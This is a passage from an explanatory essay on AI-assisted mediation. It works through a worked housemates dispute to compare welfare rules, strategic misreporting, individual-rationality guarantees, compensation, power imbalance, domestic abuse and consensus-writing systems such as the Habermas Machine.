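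If all amounts are equally likely, a beneficial deal exists half the time. The best procedure that meets the other conditions reaches a deal only when the defendant's limit exceeds the claimant's by at least £250, which happens in about 28% of all cases. The missed deals are the least valuable ones, so the parties still get about 84% of the possible gains. Some impasses are therefore unavoidable when people bargain strategically, and a mediator trained to eliminate them would have to break one of the other conditions, most likely voluntary participation. A mediator could do better by inferring the parties' limits from other evidence, but parties who knew this would presumably hide that evidence too.

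### Learning from what people do

Learning people's preferences from their behaviour may not stop them from misrepresenting those preferences when a machine serves several people. In an assistance game, a machine helps a person without being told their goals, and learns them from the person's behaviour. A single person benefits when the machine learns their goals accurately. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) extends the idea to several people. The machine then tries to maximise a combination of everyone's welfare, such as the sum or the minimum, while each person wants it to favour them. Gibbard's theorem applies again, because each person's behaviour influences the machine's choice as a vote would.

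The researchers showed this on a small simulated grid. Two people each demonstrated a route, and a standard learning method inferred what they valued and planned a route for the machine. The second person did best by behaving naturally when the first cared only about something they both valued, but did better by demonstrating a route that misrepresented their own tastes when the first cared only about something that didn't interest the second.

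Honest demonstrations can also hide the best compromise. In a follow-up with the same main title, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) give an example with three actions. One person values them at 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and another values them at 0, 0.4 and 0.6. The middle action has the largest total, 0.8, but neither person would demonstrate it. Likewise, a machine that watched the housemates would see Ana and Ben choose A and Chloe choose D, and learn nothing about B or C.

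The follow-up offers a remedy for lying, which its researchers call a collegial mechanism. The demonstrations have to matter to the people who give them. Each person then maximises

β × (welfare from their own demonstration) + (expected welfare from what the machine does afterwards),

where β measures how much the demonstration matters in comparison. Anyone who pretends to want something else has to live with it during the demonstration. If welfare comes in whole numbers from 0 to M and β is greater than M, this cost always exceeds anything a person could gain by misleading the machine, whatever rule it follows.

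That guarantee holds only under a very demanding condition. M is 100 on the housemates' scale, so each would have to care more than a hundred times as much about the demonstration as about the lasting arrangement. If the demonstration is a trial week before a year-long agreement, they would probably care far more about the agreement.

Smaller values of β still reduce the incentive to vote dishonestly. Fickinger and colleagues consider three people who vote among three options, with ties broken at random and each person's welfare from the three options adding up to 1. Suppose one of the others votes for a person's second choice and the other votes for their third. An honest vote then produces a three-way tie, worth a third to that person on average, so someone who values their second choice at more than a third does better by voting for it instead. This applies to a third of all possible preferences.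 If voting for an option also means experiencing it once, so that β is 1, the share falls to a ninth.

For the housemates, this suggests giving some weight to choices that involved a sacrifice, such as Chloe's nights at a friend's flat, and trying B and C for a few weeks each before asking for ratings. Ben could still lie about his evenings, but he would have to act as though he disliked C while his friends were there.

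### A system that makes many small decisions

Instead of seeking a single settlement, the housemates might ask their assistant a stream of small questions, such as whether a friend may stay until midnight on Thursday. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) shows how to calculate such a system's effect on each person. The method assumes that people value an outcome as a weighted sum of its features. The system's "impact" is a list of how much of each feature its decisions add or remove, on average, compared with choosing at random. A person's welfare is the sum of these changes, each multiplied by that person's weight for the feature.

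For example, suppose the assistant's decisions add 6 evenings of company a month and remove 10 hours of quiet. If Ana values an evening of company at 5 and an hour of quiet at 1, her welfare changes by 6 × 5 − 10 × 1 = 20. If Chloe values them at 2 and 4, hers changes by 6 × 2 − 10 × 4 = −28.

Because welfare is linear in the impact, a designer can use standard methods to maximise total welfare while guaranteeing each person a minimum. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the solution is the same as maximising a weighted total, with extra weight for the people who would otherwise fall below their minimum. In the shared house, guaranteeing Chloe an average of at least 40 would mean choosing proposal A one week in five and B in the other four. This has the same effect as raising her weight to 1.2, the point at which A and B tie. Her welfare would still be 20 every fifth week, so a designer who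 wants to protect her every week has to apply the minimum to each week separately.

They also find procedures that never reward lying. Gibbard's result doesn't rule these out, because it assumes people could have any kind of preference, and linear preferences are a narrower class. One procedure settles each question by a vote, and another lets a randomly chosen person decide. On the housemates' original figures, the random procedure would produce A two-thirds of the time and D one-third, giving Chloe an average of 31, well below what she would get with no deal. In the worst case, when one person feels strongly and everyone else slightly prefers the opposite, the random procedure can lose nearly all of the achievable welfare.

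On the same assumptions, training an ordinary chatbot on pooled human feedback gives it the same average impact as if it answered each question the way a randomly chosen labeller would. A mediator trained this way has an aggregation rule, even if its developers never discussed one.

The researchers applied several rules to real choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot replies. Among 2,387 people who had compared chatbot replies, the plain total, pooled feedback and the random procedure all left some people worse off than random choices would have. Setting a minimum for everyone prevented this but lowered the average, and most of the drop came from protecting a small number of people.

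The results depend on people's preferences being linear in features the designer has chosen, and on knowing roughly which questions the system will face. The baseline is random decisions, whereas a mediator's would be having no assistant at all, so Chloe could do as well as the baseline and still be worse off than without the assistant. The minimums also rely on what people report, which again gives people an incentive to exaggerate how badly off they are.

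### Matching the rule to the dispute

Choosing the option with the highest unweighted total welfare is the best rule for frequent, minor disputes among people who take turns at losing, such as disputes over who uses the bathroom first. The mediator should record who loses each time, because the argument for the rule fails if it is always the same person. The rule is a poor one for a single decision in which someone loses a lot.

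Maximising the parties' total welfare, while leaving nobody worse off than with no deal, suits disputes about money. The parties share a unit, and the mediator can often check what would happen without a settlement. If a small claim would probably bring £800 in court after costs, neither side can easily pretend otherwise. The no-deal floor is much weaker when it depends on how someone privately feels about a quarrel.

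When the parties are trading concessions on several issues and have no common unit for measuring welfare, the Nash rule has the strongest case, since the mediator needs to know only how each person compares the proposals with having no deal. The rule is reasonable between business partners who could both walk away, but it is a bad choice if one of them can't, or if one has deliberately made the no-deal outcome worse.

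Choosing the option that leaves the worst-off person best off makes sense for basic needs that someone can verify, such as sleep during exams or a room temperature that a sick person can tolerate. Applying this rule only to the need in question is safer than applying it to the whole settlement, where the rule would favour tiny improvements for the worst-off person over everything else. Voting works for large groups with low stakes, and drawing lots works when people have equal claims to something they can't divide.

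In the dispute over guests, C seems the best starting point, because any of the three housemates could refuse a deal and keep quarrelling, they have no shared unit for comparing their welfare, and C gives each of them roughly three-quarters of what they could hope to gain. If Chloe has exams, the mediator could add a few weeks of D. It should also tell the housemates that B has a higher total and what Chloe would lose under it, because they may reasonably prefer a different rule from the mediator's.

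## Protecting the people who would end up worse off

Ana and Ben may not want to settle for C (guests until 10 pm on three nights) when A (guests every night) has the largest total. A would leave Chloe at 20, but how much she loses depends on the baseline. The table shows how far above or below four possible baselines each proposal would leave her. The legal entitlement baseline is 48, assuming that a local rule bans loud noise after 10 pm and allowing for the effort and ill feeling of getting it enforced.

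| Baseline | Chloe's welfare there | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No deal | 40 | −20 | +5 | +10 | +13 |
| Legal entitlement | 48 | −28 | −3 | +2 | +5 |
| C, the choice under the Nash rule | 50 | −30 | −5 | 0 | +3 |
| D, her best option | 53 | −33 | −8 | −3 | 0 |

In most settlements, most people don't get their best option. Ana, for example, is 20 points short of hers under C and 37 short under D. No mediator can therefore promise to prevent that kind of loss. Comparing a proposal with the option a fairer rule would choose helps to explain to Ana and Ben what Chloe would lose under B (guests until 11 pm on four nights). But people who disagree about which rule is fairer will also disagree about whether she has lost anything.

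The no-deal outcome is the natural baseline for mediation because Chloe can fall back on it. However, the others can lower it, for instance by playing loud music every night. The music doesn't change her legal entitlement, but that entitlement helps her only if she knows about the rule and dares to use it. If she did, her no-deal outcome would already be 48. The law can also favour one side, for instance if only Ana's name is on the lease.

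A mediator can combine the two by asking what each person would get without a settlement if everyone obeyed the law and kept the promises they had already made. Under that baseline, Ana gains nothing by making the quarrel nastier.

### Whether one person's loss can be justified

Utilitarians count a point of welfare equally whoever has it, so they accept Chloe's loss under A. They add that refusing every change that hurts someone favours whoever is comfortable with things as they are.

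They can also argue that losses even out. The economist John Hicks expected that if a society kept choosing the policies with the larger total, almost everyone would eventually be better off. The housemates' figures give this argument some support. Suppose each dispute in a series leaves one person, chosen at random, at 20 and the other two at an average of 87.5, as under A. There is an 11% chance that the same person loses the first three disputes. Over ten disputes, a person's average falls below 40 only if they lose at least eight, and the chance of that happening to any of the three is about 1%.

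But Chloe's average drops below 40 once she loses more than about 70% of the disputes. That could easily happen in this house, because Ana and Ben like company and Chloe likes quiet, so she would probably lose every dispute about guests, music and parties.

Rawls made the more basic objection that utilitarianism "does not take seriously the distinction between persons." Chloe might sensibly put up with an hour at the dentist for her own comfort later, but under A she gives up her sleep for somebody else's benefit. Utilitarians reply that they count each person precisely because they recognise that people are separate.

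T. M. Scanlon, another philosopher, would have the group compare individual complaints instead of adding them up. In a choice between A and B, Chloe can complain that she would lose 25 points under A. Ben would lose 20 under B, and Ana would lose 10. Chloe's complaint is the largest, so B wins. On a simple version of this test, B also beats C and D, because Ana would lose more from a move to either one than Chloe would gain. Someone can therefore reject A without believing that the worst-off person must always have priority.

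For a mediator, consent matters more than either theory. Unlike a government, a mediator has no authority to impose a loss on someone for the general good. Chloe will accept A only if she misjudges it, feels unable to refuse, or knowingly chooses to make a sacrifice. She has a right to make that sacrifice. But the argument that losses even out justifies A only if all three people agree to a policy covering many disputes before they know who will lose, and can leave if it turns out badly.

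### Floors and vetoes

The safeguards differ in what they cost and in how well they protect Chloe.

| Arrangement | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A with no safeguard | 90 | 85 | 20 | 195 |
| Largest total with nobody below no deal (B) | 80 | 65 | 45 | 190 |
| Chloe vetoes everything except D | 53 | 53 | 53 | 159 |
| A, with compensation for Chloe | 70 | 70 | 55 | 195 |
| Each person chooses every third week (average) | 78 | 74 | 31 | 183 |

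Requiring individual rationality lowers the total by 5 points here, or less than 3%. The loss is this small only because B is on the list. If Chloe had the other room to fall back on, only D would be left, and the loss would rise to 36 points. When the loss is large, a mediator should look for more proposals before anyone concludes that Chloe is asking too much.

The mediator applies this floor using its own estimates, which may be badly wrong about how much noise bothers Chloe. A veto protects her even then, because she makes the decision herself. However, she can use it to hold out for D, which would hurt the others far more than it would help her. Ana and Ben can veto D in turn, and the quarrel would then continue. A veto also does little for someone who says "it's fine, I guess" to everything, so a mediator needs both safeguards.

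Developers' claims that their systems guarantee individual rationality need checking. Singh (2026), in *Conditional Graph Diffusion for Negotiation Support*, reports an individual rationality rate of at least 0.997 for a system that recommends deals between two people. The system starts with random numbers and refines them over 200 steps into a pair of scores, one for each person. At every step, a correction raises the score of anyone below their no-deal value. The system then searches for the actual division of the goods whose scores come closest to that pair. Without the correction, the rate fell to 0.49 on artificial negotiations and to 0.07 and 0.04 on two collections of human ones.

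In the main tests, the no-deal value was zero, so any positive score passed. By that standard A would pass too, because Chloe gets 20. Singh also tried two higher estimates of the no-deal value and got the same rates. However, the rates measure the recommended scores, not what people receive from the final division.

The two can differ widely. In one of the human collections, two campers divide food, water and firewood, and each camper's values for the three items add up to 1. Singh also measures a "security gap", which compares each camper's score with the value of that camper's two favourite items. Those two items must be worth at least two-thirds of the total. The reported gap is only 0.008 for both campers together, so their recommended scores must add up to at least 1.32 on average. The scores from the real divisions added up to only 1.071. Two people can't both have two of the three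 items, so nobody could deliver the scores the system recommended.

This undermines the paper's claim that its security gaps are up to 70 times smaller than the Nash rule's, because the Nash figures come from real divisions. Singh considers the difference between recommended and real scores negligible for individual rationality when the no-deal value is zero, which is plausible because almost any division gives both people something. But the Nash rule also met this easy standard every time, and its totals were 1% to 3% higher. Anyone buying a mediator with such a guarantee should ask which no-deal values the developer used and whether the rate refers to what people actually got.

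### Compensation

Ana and Ben could keep A and compensate Chloe for her loss. If Ana gives up 20 points and Ben 15, and Chloe receives all 35, the three end up at 70, 70 and 55. All three do better than with no deal, and the total is still 195. Chloe is slightly better off than under D, her favourite. Compared with C, Ana does equally well and the other two do better.

Yan, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive Mechanisms for Welfare Maximization Under Individual Rationality in Noncooperative Dynamical Systems*, give a general formula for such payments. They study competing agents, mostly firms, whose regulator can tax some and subsidise others but can't add or remove money. For a proposal x, the payment to person i is

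ηᵢ × (total under x − total with no deal) + (i's welfare with no deal − i's welfare under x).

The second part brings each person back to their no-deal level, and the first part divides what is left into shares ηᵢ, which can't be negative and must add up to 1. Under A the surplus is 195 − 120 = 75. With shares of 0.4 for Ana, 0.4 for Ben and 0.2 for Chloe, Chloe's payment is 0.2 × 75 + (40 − 20) = 35. The same calculation gives −20 for Ana and −15 for Ben, and a negative result means that the person pays.

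Yan and colleagues prove that payments can protect everyone only if the proposal's total is at least as large as the total with no deal. If it is, every set of payments that protects everyone has this form. But the formula doesn't determine the shares, so it prevents losses without guaranteeing fair treatment. With a share of zero, Chloe would get 20 points, end up at 40 and gain nothing from the settlement, while Ana and Ben divided the whole surplus.

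The arithmetic also requires something the housemates can give each other that is worth the same to each of them. Suppose £5 a month is worth one point to everyone. Chloe would then get £100 a month from Ana and £75 from Ben. But if Chloe is richer and £5 is worth only half a point to her, the £175 gives her 17.5 points instead of 35, and she ends up at 37.5, which is less than she would have with no deal. Differences between the housemates can also help. If Ana doesn't mind cleaning and Chloe hates it, Ana can take over Chloe's chores and lose little by it. Some losses, such as lost sleep in the week of a final exam, are hard to make up for with money or chores.

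Economists often use the Kaldor-Hicks criterion, which grew out of work by Nicholas Kaldor and Hicks in 1939. It counts a change as an improvement if the winners *could* compensate the losers and still be better off, even if they never do. A passes easily against no deal, since Ana and Ben gain 95 points between them and Chloe loses 20. If they then pay her nothing, she still ends up at 20. When welfare can pass freely between people, the test is equivalent to checking whether total welfare has risen.

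The criterion is easier to defend for governments, which can choose efficient policies and deal with inequality separately through taxes. A shared house has no such tax system, so if a mediator justifies A by saying that the others could compensate Chloe, the agreement has to include the payments, a date for the first one, and a clause ending A if they stop. The others should also pay her before the extra guests arrive. Yan and colleagues guarantee only that nobody is worse off once the system has settled down, and an agent's payoff may fall below its baseline before then.

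Their work also shows that favouring one person can backfire, which they call the "agent priority paradox". If the regulator gives one agent a much larger weight, the best outcome by that weighting can have a total no higher than the baseline. That leaves no surplus to share, so everyone, including the favoured agent, gets their baseline payoff. The effect is milder for the housemates, where giving Chloe a weight above 8 selects D, which has a surplus of 39, over A, which has a surplus of 75. If Ana and Ben will really pay, Chloe is better off with a generous share of A's surplus than with a heavy weight in choosing the proposal, but if they won't, D is safer for her.

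Individual rationality protects only the people whose welfare is in the calculation. In one of the simulations by Yan and colleagues, four firms sell competing products. The mechanism leaves no firm worse off, but all four raise their prices, one of them from about 3.26 to 4.23. Yan and colleagues present this as a possible tool for controlling prices without harming companies, but the customers who pay the higher prices have no payoff in the model. The housemates could likewise reach a settlement that benefits each of them at the expense of the neighbour on the other side of the living-room wall, so the mediator should ask who else will hear the music.

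### Taking turns and asking a human

Taking turns is often unfair, although it sounds fair. If each housemate chooses the rule every third week, Chloe averages 31, the same as if a randomly picked housemate decided each time. Giving everyone the same number of turns treats the three equally only if their wishes are equally opposed, and here two of them want the same thing.

The mediator could instead alternate between outcomes, with one week of A followed by two weeks of D. That would give Chloe an average of 42, but Ana would average about 65 and Ben 64, and all three would do better under B. Rotation is more useful for things that people can't split, such as who gets the living room on New Year's Eve. It also works only if people stay long enough to get their turn, which Chloe wouldn't if she gave way all spring and moved out in June.

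A more careful method is to keep a running record of how much each person has gained or lost compared with no deal, and to favour whoever is furthest behind when two proposals are close. This works only if the disputes are comparable and the mediator remembers them. It also gives everyone a reason to exaggerate their past losses.

The mediator can also refer the case to a human, which takes time and money and may mean telling a stranger about a private quarrel. Referral makes sense when someone might fall well below the floor and asking them hasn't settled the matter, or when the parties disagree about their legal rights. The human should hear from Chloe before seeing the machine's recommendation, because it is easy to approve a finished draft.

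### When the person who would lose has less power

All these safeguards require Chloe to speak up, which is harder when the others have power over her. In *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested whether an AI system could help. They randomly divided 96 people in South Korea into 24 groups of three "seniors" and one "junior". The groups discussed two workplace decisions in an online chat, promoting a team leader and choosing a contractor.

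The researchers created the disagreement by giving the seniors instructions that favoured a safe choice and the junior instructions that called for a bold one. The seniors also believed they would decide whether the junior received a bonus, though everyone got the same pay. Each group had one discussion without AI and one with a system based on GPT-4o, in varying order.

In half of the groups, the system posted a counterargument of its own after every eight messages, usually as a gentle question. In the other half, it did this too, but the junior could also send it private messages, which it rephrased and posted as its own ideas. Only the junior knew about this channel. By mixing the junior's points with the system's own, the researchers hoped to hide even the fact that someone in the group disagreed.

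The table shows the juniors' average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7, and how much they typed.

| | No AI | AI counterarguments | Counterarguments and private channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt safe to speak | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Felt marginalised | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Overall experience of the process | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |
| Characters typed | 578 | 535 | 709 |

The private channel, which the researchers had expected to protect the juniors, made them feel less safe and more marginalised. Both changes were statistically significant. The juniors also felt they had less influence and support from teammates. With the counterarguments alone, they felt less marginalised and were happier with the process, but their sense of safety hardly changed. The seniors' ratings varied little.

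The interviews suggest why the channel backfired. One senior said, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." The junior lost nothing personally when the seniors ignored the AI's own argument, but when they ignored a message the AI had rephrased for the junior, the junior saw their own idea dismissed and couldn't defend it without revealing that it was theirs. One junior said that this had been a little intimidating.

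Juniors had other objections. One complained that the system had put an idea too formally, and another disliked waiting eight turns for it to speak. A third wondered who would be responsible if something the AI said changed the decision. Some found it tiring to follow the discussion while working out what to tell the AI. But one person in the study was glad that the AI also disagreed with the group, because they were then not the only one who stood out.

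Lee and colleagues describe a trade-off in which the private channel increased participation but reduced safety. The evidence for the increase is weak, because the juniors sent about the same number of messages as before, and the rise in the amount they typed was no longer significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. The drop in safety is better supported, but only 12 juniors used the channel. They were also role-playing among strangers for 20 minutes, with little to fear afterwards. People who risk losing a job or a home might value secrecy more.

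Neither version changed the decisions much. The groups followed the seniors' preferences about 80% of the time, so the counterarguments made juniors happier with a process that still mostly went against them. That may be worth something, but it would be a poor result if Chloe were satisfied with the process and still couldn't sleep.

The experiment gives a mediator good reason not to present Chloe's objections as its own. In a house of three, the others already know who minds the noise and would easily guess that the objections were hers. The professional codes also forbid mediators to misrepresent material facts. If Chloe wants help with wording, the mediator could follow Lee and colleagues' suggestion to let the sender preview, edit and approve the message and choose when it goes out. They also suggest asking every member to respond to a counterargument before the group decides. Ana and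 Ben could each be required to answer "What would this do to Chloe's sleep?" before they vote. They could still outvote her, so she would still need the floor and the veto.

### When mediation is the wrong procedure

The safeguards can all fail when one person is afraid of another. Suppose Ben has threatened to hurt Chloe if she keeps complaining. Her no-deal outcome might then be 5, so A, at 20, would count as an improvement for her. She has a veto but is too afraid to use it. Compensation would pay her to put up with the threat, and if Ben reads her phone, he can see what she said in private.

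A settlement can do harm even if both people sign it willingly, so a mediator that measures success by signed agreements may count a harmful one as a success. For example, an agreement between separated parents might require a woman to meet a violent former partner every Friday to hand over their child, and might also require her to keep quiet about what he did.

The Model Standards tell mediators who learn of domestic abuse or violence between the parties to take appropriate steps, which can include postponing or ending the mediation. The Istanbul Convention, a Council of Europe treaty on violence against women and domestic violence, requires its member states to ban mandatory mediation in cases of the violence it covers. The convention still allows voluntary mediation, but practitioners disagree about it. Defenders argue that some victims prefer it to a slow and hostile court case, if they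 have a lawyer and never have to be in the same room as the other person. Critics answer that people can't bargain unless they are able to refuse, and that putting a victim in a separate room doesn't restore that ability.

An AI mediator is badly placed to make this judgement. It might notice that Chloe suddenly drops all her demands, or that her messages start to sound like Ben's, but there are innocent explanations for both. It can't see bruises or tell who is standing behind her. It should therefore ask each person privately, before and during the mediation, whether they feel safe and free to say no. If the answer is worrying, it shouldn't look for a fair compromise between the threat and the complaint.

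Stopping can be dangerous too. If the mediator ends the session a minute after Chloe's private answer, Ben may guess what she said. The parties should agree at the outset that the mediator may stop at any time without giving reasons, so that it doesn't have to lie about why it stopped. The mediator should ask Chloe privately whether it is safe to send her anything, and then direct her to a domestic abuse service rather than another mediator, or to the police if she is in immediate danger.

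Hard bargaining is different from coercion, though the line can be difficult to draw. If Ana says she will look for another housemate when the lease ends, she may be within her rights. If she says she will put Chloe's belongings on the street tonight, she is threatening to break the law. The baseline that assumes everyone obeys the law helps to distinguish the two, because it includes Ana's lawful plan and excludes her threat.

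Some disputes are unsuitable for mediation even when no party is afraid. A person who can't understand the terms can't consent to them. If a landlord refuses to repair a boiler that leaks gas, the tenants need the repair more than a compromise. When many people have the same complaint against one company, a series of private settlements may prevent a court from ever ruling on the practice.

### A record that lets people contest a loss

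Chloe can't object to a loss that she can't see. A mediator should keep a record of each proposal from which she could reconstruct how it treated her. If it recommended B, her part of the record might look like this:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 40 with no deal, confirmed by Chloe on 3 May |
| Estimate under B | 45, inferred from two private answers |
| Chance that B leaves her below no deal | 8% |
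| Rule | Largest total with nobody below no deal |
| Other proposals | A excluded because of the floor; C and D have lower totals |
| Compensation | None |
| Earlier disputes | Smallest gain in 5 of the last 6 |
| Objections | None so far; open until 17 May |

The record should show which figures Chloe gave and which the mediator guessed, because she can correct a guess more easily if she knows it is one. After a correction, the mediator should run the comparison again and tell her whether the recommendation has changed. If the settlement includes compensation, the record should also show the dates Ana and Ben actually paid.

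The entry on earlier disputes would show whether the same person repeatedly gains least, which no single settlement can show. If chance alone decided who gained least, one of the three would come last in at least five out of six disputes only about 5% of the time. A run like that is enough to justify a review of the rule by someone other than the mediator, though it doesn't prove that the mediator is biased, since Chloe may simply have unusual tastes for that house.

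If the others saw all of this, they would learn what Chloe said in private. Ana and Ben should see the baseline in general terms, the rule, the list of proposals and any payments due, while each person's estimates stay in a private part. A human reviewer could see everything if all three agreed beforehand. Anything Chloe says about threats or violence should be kept out of both parts, because Ben might get her password.

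An objection must also have some effect. The simplest arrangement is for the housemates to go back to their previous rule while someone all three have accepted reviews the complaint. Ana could then delay a settlement by objecting to everything, so the suspension should have a time limit, unless the complaint is that the settlement is making someone unsafe. In that case, the suspension should last as long as the danger does.

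## Drafting a proposal that a whole group can accept

So far the housemates have had four ready-made proposals to choose from. A real mediator has to write its proposals, and the wording can determine whether people accept them. Chloe might reject "guests leave at ten" as a grudging concession, but accept the same time if the proposal also explains why it matters to her.

The Habermas Machine is a system for writing texts that a group will endorse. Google DeepMind built it and named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that people who deliberate rationally under ideal conditions will come to agree. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested it on political questions in experiments with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom.

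### How the Habermas Machine writes a statement

A group, usually of five people, considers a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each person spends five minutes writing a private opinion of 10 to 200 words. A language model reads all the opinions and writes 16 candidate statements for the group. A second, smaller model then estimates how much each person would agree with each statement, based on the opinion that person wrote.

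The researchers trained the second model on real participants' rankings, which they broke up into pairs. For each person, the model gives every statement a score s. Training adjusts the scores so that the probability of that person preferring statement X to statement Y comes close to

1 / (1 + e^−(s_X − s_Y)).

When two candidates have equal scores, the predicted chance that the person prefers either one is 50%, and a one-point lead raises the leader's chance to 73%. The system ranks the candidates by score for each person, then combines these predicted rankings to pick a winner, as in an election.

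The system repeats this procedure several times to produce several winning statements, which the participants rate and rank. The same voting rule, applied to their actual rankings, picks the group's favourite. Each person privately writes a critique of it, and the system drafts new statements from the opinions, the critiques and the favourite. The participants vote on these, then choose between the best original statement and the best revised one. The process takes about 15 minutes per question. The participants never talk to each other, so it resembles a series of caucuses.

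### Counting the predicted votes

Suppose the mediator has drafted three opening statements for the housemates:

- Welcome: "Friends are part of what makes this a home, and we want them to feel at ease here."
- Balance: "Friends are welcome, and we keep the living room quiet once someone has gone to bed."
- Rest: "People need to sleep in their own home, so we ask each other before inviting anyone."

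It predicts these rankings:

| | Ana | Ben | Chloe |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice | Welcome | Balance | Rest |
| Second choice | Balance | Welcome | Balance |
| Third choice | Rest | Rest | Welcome |

Each statement is one person's first choice, so counting only first choices gives a tie. The Habermas Machine uses the Schulze method, which compares the statements in pairs. Ben and Chloe prefer Balance to Welcome, and Ana and Ben prefer Balance to Rest, so Balance wins both comparisons by two to one. The Schulze method always chooses a statement that beats every other, so it chooses Balance.

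Sometimes no statement beats all the others. Suppose that in a group of seven, P beats Q by 5 votes to 2, Q beats R by 5 to 2, and R beats P by 4 to 3. The method then compares chains of victories, where a chain's strength is the number of votes for the winner in its narrowest win. P has a chain to R through Q with a strength of 5, while R beats P with a strength of 4, so P ranks above R. P also beats Q with a strength of 5, while Q's only chain to P goes through R and has a strength of 4, so P ranks above Q as well and wins.

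The Schulze method also stops near copies of a proposal from taking votes from each other. This is useful with language models, which often write the same thing several times in slightly different words. If people voted only for their favourite, five near copies of Balance could split its support and let Rest win.

### An earlier system that compared welfare rules

The Habermas Machine grew out of a system that combined people's predicted levels of agreement instead of their rankings. Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, also had a language model write 16 candidates, and then picked the one with the largest value of

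W = [(u₁^(1−α) + … + u_n^(1−α)) / n]^(1/(1−α)).

Here u_i is person i's predicted agreement, and α determines how much extra attention goes to people with low figures. At α = 0 the formula gives the ordinary average. At α = 1 the researchers replace it with the nth root of the product, and when α is very large only the lowest figure matters. A designer can therefore move from the utilitarian rule to Rawls's by changing one number. With the housemates' welfare figures, the formula selects A at α = 0, B at 1, C at 3 and D at 20. (It selects B at α = 1, where the Nash rule selected C, because it multiplies each person's whole welfare and not the gain over no deal.)

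Bakker and colleagues varied α so that the system chose statements by the average, the product or the minimum, and found no reliable difference in how people rated them. Even the statements chosen to please the most dissatisfied member pleased that member no more than those chosen for the highest average. The researchers suspect that the version using the average already helped dissenters a good deal.

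The candidates may also have been too similar for the choice of welfare rule to matter. The rules rank A, B, C and D differently because those proposals give the housemates very different evenings, whereas 16 wordings of a moderate opinion differ little. The null result is therefore no reason to think the rule is unimportant in a settlement.

In a later essay, *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), Tessler and others favour rankings, because adding up how much each person agrees requires comparing how strongly different people feel, and may reward exaggeration.

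Both systems used versions of Chinchilla, a language model from 2022, so their prose is a poor guide to what current models can write. Still, Tessler and colleagues found evidence that special training helped their version of Chinchilla do better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, a larger and newer model that had only written instructions.

### What the experiments found

To compare the machine with human mediators, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and randomly made one member of each the mediator. The mediators received some training and could earn a generous bonus for each statement that the group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time, a small lead over amateurs, and the experiment included no professional mediators. The machine produced a statement in seconds, while the humans needed several minutes. Tessler and colleagues consider speed, fairness and scale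 more important than beating people at the task.

The machine's statements averaged 126 words against 105, and length affected people's ratings, but participants still agreed more with the machine's statements after a statistical correction for length. Outside raters found them clearer, more informative and better at capturing the majority's view. According to the paper's summary, these raters also scored the machine higher for perceived fairness. According to the main text, they thought its statements less likely to express the writer's own opinion, but their ratings showed no significant difference in whether the texts summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view.

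The critiques improved the statements. In three further samples totalling 1,692 people, participants preferred the revised statement 64% to 68% of the time. People might favour a text because they have worked on it, so the researchers ran another experiment in which everyone wrote critiques but the machine used them for only some of the new statements. Groups ranked the statements that used the critiques higher than those that didn't.

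People also moved closer together. The researchers scored each group by subtracting the smaller side's percentage from the larger side's, so a 3–2 split scores 20 and a 4–1 split scores 60. The score rose by about 8 points on average, the same rise as if one in five groups split 3–2 had become 4–1. In the first sample, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. When another 372 people read each other's opinions without any group statement, the score didn't change.

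An exploratory analysis found a similar shift towards agreement in the rounds that human mediators won, so a good group statement may bring people together whether a person or an AI writes it.

The treatment of minorities is harder to judge. The researchers used another language model to place each text on a line between "agree" and "disagree", and estimated how much weight the group statements gave to minority opinions. Minorities made up 29% of a divided group on average. The weight of their opinions rose from 0.29 in the first statements to 0.36 in the revised ones, presumably because people in the minority had more to criticise. The measure is rough, since the positions of people's opinions on this line correlated at only 0.64 with their own ratings of the issue.

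The participants' own views shifted the other way, towards the majority. The majority grew in 29% to 32% of rounds, and the minority in 20% to 26%. A text can give a minority extra space while some people in that minority move towards the majority view.

Most participants came from an online recruitment platform. For a virtual citizens' assembly, the researchers recruited 200 people who matched the British population in age, gender, ethnicity, socioeconomic status and region. (*The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes all 5,734 as a representative sample, but only these 200 were.) They met online for three weekly sessions of an hour in April and May 2023 and discussed nine questions, without the expert testimony usual in such assemblies. Agreement within groups rose here too. On five questions, people in different groups also tended to move in the same direction:

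| Position | Agreed before | Agreed after |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country | 39% | 51% |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net zero emissions | 75% | 80% |

Views on Brexit didn't change. The evidence for the shifts on national pride, the minimum wage and net zero is marginal, and the researchers looked at nine questions, so some of these shifts could be due to chance. They found no significant link between the positions the machine's statements favoured and the direction in which groups moved, though a test of this size could miss a modest influence.

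In all these experiments, people rated how far they agreed with statements about public policy and how good the arguments were, and ranked the statements against each other. In two-thirds of the rounds, participants said that the final statement expressed their current view better than their own original opinion did. That is an impressive result, but they didn't have to carry out what the statement recommended, give up anything for it, or live with the other four people in their group afterwards.

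### Objections to consensus statements

Maximising endorsement favours statements that nobody could object to. Bakker and colleagues print a randomly chosen example about whether to lower speed limits. Two participants were mostly content with the current limits. The third wanted lower ones, because fast driving pollutes, wastes fuel and causes deaths. The group statement says the current limits are appropriate and calls for stricter enforcement and more education about fuel efficiency and pollution. It includes some of the dissenter's reasons but not the lower limits they were meant to support. The dissenter might still endorse it, since every sentence sounds sensible.

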